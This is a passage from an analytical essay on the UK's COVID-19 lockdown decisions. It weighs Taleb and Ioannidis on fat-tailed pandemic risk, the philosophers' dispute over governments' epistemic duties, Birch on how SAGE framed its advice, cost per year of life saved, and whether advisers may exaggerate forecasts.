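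Waiting saves the £2 billion if the forecast is wrong, but some of the harm becomes unavoidable if the forecast is right. Here, waiting is better only if at least £5.3 billion of harm can still be prevented a week later and the survey gives a clear answer on time.

Waiting to act in March 2020 meant many more deaths. According to later modelling cited in *Science and policy in extremis*, between 20,000 and 28,000 people in England had caught the virus by 2 March, and between 1.9 and 2.3 million had caught it by 23 March, a more than fourfold increase each week. At a fatality rate of 1%, the infections up to 2 March would lead to about 240 deaths, and those up to 23 March to about 20,000.

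### Extreme risks, on both sides

This rule needs a value for L, but Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, doubts that anyone can supply one for a pandemic. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, analysed 2,500 years of data and found that pandemic deaths are extremely fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the total.

In a distribution of this kind, the probability that a pandemic kills at least x people falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), and Cirillo and Taleb estimated that α is below 1. To see why that matters, take α = 0.5, so that the probability halves each time the death toll quadruples, and assume a 40% chance of at least a million deaths:

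- 1 to 4 million deaths: 20% likely, adding at least 0.2 million to the average
- 4 to 16 million deaths: 10% likely, adding at least 0.4 million
- 16 to 64 million deaths: 5% likely, adding at least 0.8 million

Each rarer group of pandemics adds more to the average death toll than the one before, so the average keeps rising as rarer pandemics are included. The world's population limits the real toll, but the average still depends mostly on catastrophes that hardly ever appear in the records.

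In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) conclude that a single-number forecast of pandemic deaths is unscientific even if it comes true. They add that uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected toll. A thousand infections that double eight times become 256,000. If six and ten doublings are equally likely, the result is either 64,000 or 1,024,000, for an average of 544,000.

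Taleb and colleagues think precaution does not need a forecast. A passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane without estimating the chance of a crash, and Dutch engineers build dykes for extreme seas rather than average ones. For risks that multiply through a whole society, they want "evidence of no harm" before people carry on as normal. They use the term "delay fallacy" for the argument that we should wait to decide because we will know more later. They had in mind John Ioannidis, who objected in March 2020 that governments were acting without reliable data. They also object to his comparison of under-65s' risk of dying from COVID-19 with the risk of driving 13 to 101 miles a day, because car accidents are not contagious.

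Ioannidis and colleagues reply that anyone who considers extreme outcomes should consider them for every kind of harm, including the harm a lockdown does to health, the economy and society. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts but had received unreliable ones, while Taleb thought single-number forecasts were the wrong thing to give them.

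Ioannidis and colleagues are right that precaution has to apply to lockdowns as well as to inaction. Nobody could have shown that closing much of an economy would do no harm, so Taleb's standard, applied evenly, would forbid both. To favor lockdowns, he also needs to assume that their worst case is less extreme or easier to reverse than that of inaction. That is plausible for the first few weeks, since a government can lift a lockdown but cannot undo infections. It becomes less plausible as firms close for good and children miss more school.

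Taleb's argument also applies better to January 2020 than to late March. Taleb and colleagues want to stop such a risk early, while that takes little disruption, and in January hardly anyone knew how deadly the virus was. By mid-March the top of Imperial's range for the fatality rate was 1.4%. If everyone in the UK had caught the virus, that would have meant about 940,000 deaths, or more if overwhelmed hospitals or a new variant raised the rate. That toll would have been terrible, but ministers could weigh it against the harm a lockdown would do.

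Andrew Gelman mostly sided with Taleb. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, he wrote that the whole distribution of possible outcomes matters and that single-number forecasts are "close to useless". But he also called forecasting distributions "really hard" and thought people should do their best with what they have. Taleb and colleagues replied that the problem is worse, because a distribution built from past observations leaves out extremes that have not happened yet.

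Gelman's position is more useful to a minister, who has to use some estimate of the danger even if she never writes it down. But Taleb is right to criticize forecasts that give only the probability of crossing a threshold. If there is a 60% chance that patients will outnumber beds, the shortage could be 10% or 700%, and those call for different responses.

The two men may have disagreed less about the first lockdown than their papers suggest. Ioannidis later said, "I think lockdown was justified as an initial response," and his reason was how little anyone knew. White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021), in *When is Lockdown Justified?*, quote him to show that ignorance can be a reason to act as well as to wait.

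### Did governments owe their citizens better evidence?

The decision rule treats acting and not acting as equals. Three philosophers reject that starting point. Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties during the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, argue as follows:

1. In a liberal democracy freedom is the default, and the more a government restricts it, the stronger the justification it needs.
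2. Lockdowns restricted freedom severely and did great harm, above all to people in extreme poverty.
3. The data, models and other evidence behind the lockdowns were too poor to meet any plausible standard.
4. So the governments that imposed them failed in a duty to their citizens.

They model their argument on a criminal trial, where the state may not imprison someone on weak evidence, even though freeing a guilty person is also dangerous. In a 2020 summary for the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, they accept that refusing to lock down was risky too, and that a utilitarian would have found staying open just as hard to justify as closing. They don't claim that milder policies would have been better.

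In the worked example, the first premise amounts to counting the cost of restrictions several times. If the minister counts it three times, she needs 60% confidence in the forecast before she acts, instead of 20%. If she requires 90%, which is closer to the standard in a criminal trial, she can't impose restrictions even when she thinks a wave is 80% likely, and doing nothing then costs £6 billion more on average than imposing them.

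Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, mainly dispute the third premise, by checking the facts that Winsberg and colleagues cite to support it.

| Winsberg and colleagues' claim | Van Basshuysen and White's reply |
|---|---|
| Early fatality estimates, as high as 3.4%, were far too high | The 3.4% was WHO's figure for reported cases. Report 9 used 0.9% of all infections |
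| Report 9 was too pessimistic about intensive care | The closest scenario had a peak of 4,000 beds, and patients filled about 3,900 in England alone |
| Epidemiologists overpredict because underpredicting would hurt them more | The studies cited blame early testing, which finds the sickest patients first |
| No peer-reviewed study showed that lockdowns work | Some had appeared by early May 2020 |
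| Deaths from layoffs might already rival deaths from the virus | The source, an article on LinkedIn, put them at 63% of projected Covid deaths even in its worst case |

The worst case in that article assumed that 47 million Americans would be unemployed, about twice the actual peak. Van Basshuysen and White also found that Winsberg and colleagues had attributed a forecast of bird flu deaths to Neil Ferguson when it came from David Nabarro, a United Nations official.

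Most of these corrections hold, but two of them prove less than they seem to. The match on intensive care beds was partly luck, because Report 9's reproduction number was too low and its hospital admission rate too high, and the two errors offset each other. The match refutes the charge of pessimism but does not show that the model was good evidence. Studies from May could not have informed a decision taken on 23 March. The evidence SAGE had by then was weaker. On 25 February it had noted that measures in Wuhan, Hong Kong and Singapore seemed able to bring the reproduction number down to 1.

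Winsberg and colleagues replied in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* (2021) that their critics had misread them. They said they had argued that governments did not meet their burden of proof, which leaves open whether the lockdowns were justified anyway. They also maintained that the criticisms failed even against the position the critics had attributed to them.

They argued in part that Imperial's numbers were far too high for places with lenient rules. For Florida, they took 6.7% of Report 9's projection of 2.2 million American deaths, or about 147,000. For Sweden, they used Report 12. In *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (2021), van Basshuysen and White replied that the American projection assumed nobody would change their behaviour, and that Report 12 came from a different model. They said they aimed only to show that this argument against lockdowns rests on false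 claims, not to defend lockdowns.

They are right about Florida. Sweden is a better example for Winsberg and colleagues, because Report 12's projection for a policy like Sweden's was about six times too high. That error matters because ministers who trusted Imperial were trusting the team as well as one program. Still, Winsberg and colleagues have not established that the evidence fell below every plausible standard, and one bad projection does not show it.

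The first premise does not depend on any of these errors. White and colleagues accept it for normal times but think the standard is lower when both people's ordinary behaviour puts others at unacceptable risk and waiting for better evidence would make the harm impossible to prevent.

For the first condition, White and colleagues borrow an example from Jason Brennan, one of the three critics of the lockdowns. Brennan imagined astronauts who drink untreated water on a newly discovered planet, come home, refuse quarantine and send their children to school. He thought the state could quarantine them by force even though nobody knows whether they are infected. A lockdown differs because it confines everyone, and people might accept the risk from each other as they do with driving. White and colleagues reply that accepting the risk this way is unfair to old and ill people, who face much more of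 the danger and may have to stay at home whatever the law allows. Overwhelmed hospitals would also endanger everyone who needed other treatment.

White and colleagues also use the comparison with criminal justice to defend lockdowns. The police may hold a suspect for 24 hours on evidence that would not justify a prison sentence. On this view, thin evidence could justify the first weeks of a lockdown but not its renewal, and governments owed their citizens better evidence in May 2020 than in March, and better still by January 2021. This seems the fairest reading of the dispute, because it keeps the burden of proof on the government without requiring proof before there was time to collect any. White and colleagues limit their defence to rich countries such as the UK, which could pay people to stay at home.

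Winsberg and colleagues also do not say what a government with poor evidence should have done instead, and on 23 March Boris Johnson had to choose.

### What SAGE should have said

Ministers depended on how their advisers framed the choice. In *Science and policy in extremis*, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which sets out what each option would probably do, from "normatively heavy" advice, which recommends one of them.

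Birch shows that Ferguson was not quite right when he told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE "does not recommend policy". On 5 March SAGE advised that "the science supports" isolating cases and their households, and shielding vulnerable people about two weeks later. A paper of 9 March went further and called a subset of the available measures "ideal", which in context meant advising against using all of them.

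SAGE's reason was that it feared a disastrous second wave in the autumn. A graph sketched in the paper showed strict measures holding infections down in spring, and the second wave following once the government lifted them. That would happen if no vaccine, effective treatment, contact tracing or lasting change in behaviour arrived in the meantime, as SAGE's planning assumed. In other respects, SAGE's worst case was too optimistic. It used an R0 of 2.4, although a study in *The Lancet* had estimated 2.7 and a Los Alamos team at least 4.7. SAGE also expected surveillance to detect the epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.

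Birch therefore rejects the common complaint that SAGE was not cautious enough. SAGE was trying to prevent a catastrophe in autumn, and so advised against the measures that would have limited the one in spring. The best strategy if no vaccine was coming was a bad one if a vaccine was less than a year away, so preparing for the worst case did not also prepare for milder ones, although planners often assume it does.

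Birch argues that SAGE should have considered a wider range of futures in early March, including some with a vaccine. If it still preferred moderate measures, it should have told ministers the circumstances in which they would regret that choice. In this case, they would regret tens of thousands of deaths that earlier suppression would have prevented.

Birch thinks the advisers were right to recommend suppression outright between 16 and 18 March. Scientists should not normally do this, because voters cannot remove them and ministers can avoid explaining their own values by saying that they followed the science. He allows an exception when advisers justifiably believe that only one option will avert a catastrophe, when a neutral list of options might not lead ministers to choose it, and when the catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh the loss of accountability.

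Scientists who recommend acting on an uncertain forecast should still describe how the recommendation could go wrong. When they recommended closing schools, they should have said that children would suffer for nothing if most people had already caught the virus without noticing, and explained why it was unwise to count on that. A week later, newspapers reported a very similar possibility, raised by the Oxford study, and ministers would have been better prepared for it.

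Birch applies the same test to 21 September 2020, when SAGE gave the government a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown and the closure of bars and restaurants. The government adopted only the advice to work from home. He thinks a single clear recommendation would have been harder to sidestep.

Letting advisers recommend whatever they think is the only way out poses a difficulty, since SAGE could have believed that of its moderate strategy on 5 March. Birch answers that this belief would have been unjustified, because SAGE had considered too few options. But advisers who have considered too few options usually don't know it. Birch also demands that advisers say under what conditions they would be wrong. This is a better safeguard than his conditions for speaking bluntly, because it gives ministers something to challenge.

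### What a year of life cost

Later critics of the lockdowns had numbers that ministers lacked when they made their decisions. Wood and colleagues used figures of £1 trillion in costs and at most 3 million years of life saved, which works out to about £333,000 per year of life, compared with the NHS's usual £30,000.

The £30,000 threshold is open to question because it is meant for deciding which treatments a health service should buy, not whether to impose national restrictions. But even at £60,000, the restrictions would have cost more than five times what their benefits justified.

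The £1 trillion cost matters more. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage would have happened under any response, and White and colleagues point out that job losses and business closures had begun before governments ordered anyone to stay at home. If half the cost was unavoidable, the price falls to about £167,000 per year of life saved. But even without a law, people who stayed at home by choice would have saved some of the 3 million years of life, which raises the price again.

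Wood and colleagues think the restrictions may also have shortened lives by making people poorer. They calculate that the gap in life expectancy between England's deprived and richest areas adds up to between 140 and 290 million years of life across the UK's population. A 1% to 2% increase in that total would cancel out the 3 million years. Nobody can yet say how much of any increase came from the restrictions and how much from the pandemic. As the fact-checkers at Full Fact (2020) wrote that December, it will take years to learn the lockdowns' full effects, although a government estimate suggested that the first one had saved many thousands of lives compared with doing nothing.

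One average for the whole pandemic also hides the differences between lockdowns. Oliver Johnson (2025), in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, applied the same £30,000 threshold to early 2021 alone. Johnson is a Bristol mathematician who calls himself a "COVID centrist". Deaths in England peaked at 1,328 on 19 January and then fell by about 28% a week, with 33,773 deaths over the next 100 days. If they had fallen by only 10% a week, there would have been about 65,100, or roughly 30,000 more. At ten years of life each, the threshold gives:

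30,000 deaths × 10 years × £30,000 = £9 billion

The furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who could not work, cost an average of £3.7 billion a month. At that rate, about two and a half months of furlough would have used up the £9 billion, before counting any other cost of the lockdown or any savings in hospitals.

Johnson argues that while infections are falling, each further week of lockdown prevents fewer deaths than the last but costs about as much. All but about 1,700 of the 33,773 deaths came in the first 60 days. He suggests that the first two months may have met the threshold and that the case for later measures was weaker, which would favour short, strict lockdowns.

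Johnson's result depends on the 10% he chose for illustration and on the assumption that infections would have kept falling without a lockdown. If they would have risen instead, the lockdown saved far more than 30,000 lives, and its later weeks were also valuable because they held off a new wave while people were getting vaccinated. The dispute over cost therefore depends on what would have happened without a lockdown, which nobody can observe. But his calculation shows that an average of £333,000 is compatible with some weeks of lockdown being good value and others very poor value.

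### May advisers exaggerate to get people to act?

On 22 March 2020, the day before the lockdown, SAGE's behavioural science subgroup worried that many people did not feel threatened enough, perhaps because few people of their age were dying. It advised that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among the complacent, using "hard hitting emotional messaging". Wood and colleagues quote this as a plan to distort people's view of a medical risk to serve a public health goal.

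Wood and colleagues' examples of what followed vary in strength. One is a government poster of a healthy young woman in a mask, with a slogan saying that she wore it to protect readers and asking them to do the same for her. They argue that her own risk was tiny, probably lower over two years than the risk of a civilisation-ending volcanic eruption. But the first half of the slogan was a reasonable appeal to protect other people, and the slogan gave no numbers.

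A better example is the government's October 2021 film on long Covid, in which a 32-year-old warned viewers not to count on being young or fit. One official study had found lasting symptoms in 5% of people with confirmed infections and in 3.4% of similar people without one. That suggests the virus caused lasting symptoms in roughly one or two in a hundred infected people. In the same study, 11.7% of people reported having long Covid.

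Exaggerating a forecast causes problems even where the case for it is strongest, in an emergency when people will not react to the truth in time. In the worked example, suppose an adviser thinks a wave is 15% likely but tells the minister 30%, to be safe. The minister acts, because 30% is above her threshold of 20%, and the country loses £0.5 billion on average. If the adviser replies that her threshold is too high because she undervalues lives, the adviser has overruled an elected politician on a question of values and hidden that judgment in a probability, where nobody can challenge it. Birch's exception does not cover this, since it lets advisers say what they want done but requires them to be open about how they might be wrong.

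If the minister finds out that an adviser exaggerated, the damage grows, because she will probably start halving all her advisers' numbers, including the honest ones. The next time an adviser truthfully reported a 30% chance, she would then treat it as 15%, do nothing and give up an average gain of £1 billion. Exaggeration can work only once, but the UK had to ask people to stay at home three times in ten months.

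It is harder to quantify how the public would react to learning that scientists had exaggerated on purpose. In the vaccine experiments, people lost more trust in a representative whose confident claim turned out to be wrong than in a cautious one, but the experiments tested an ordinary mistake. People would presumably resent a deliberate exaggeration more, and they might also stop believing accurate warnings from scientists who had no part in it.

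An adviser can recommend action without changing the forecast: "This wave probably won't happen, but we think there is a 30% chance that it will. If we wait a week to be sure, we will lose most of our chance to stop it, so we recommend acting now."
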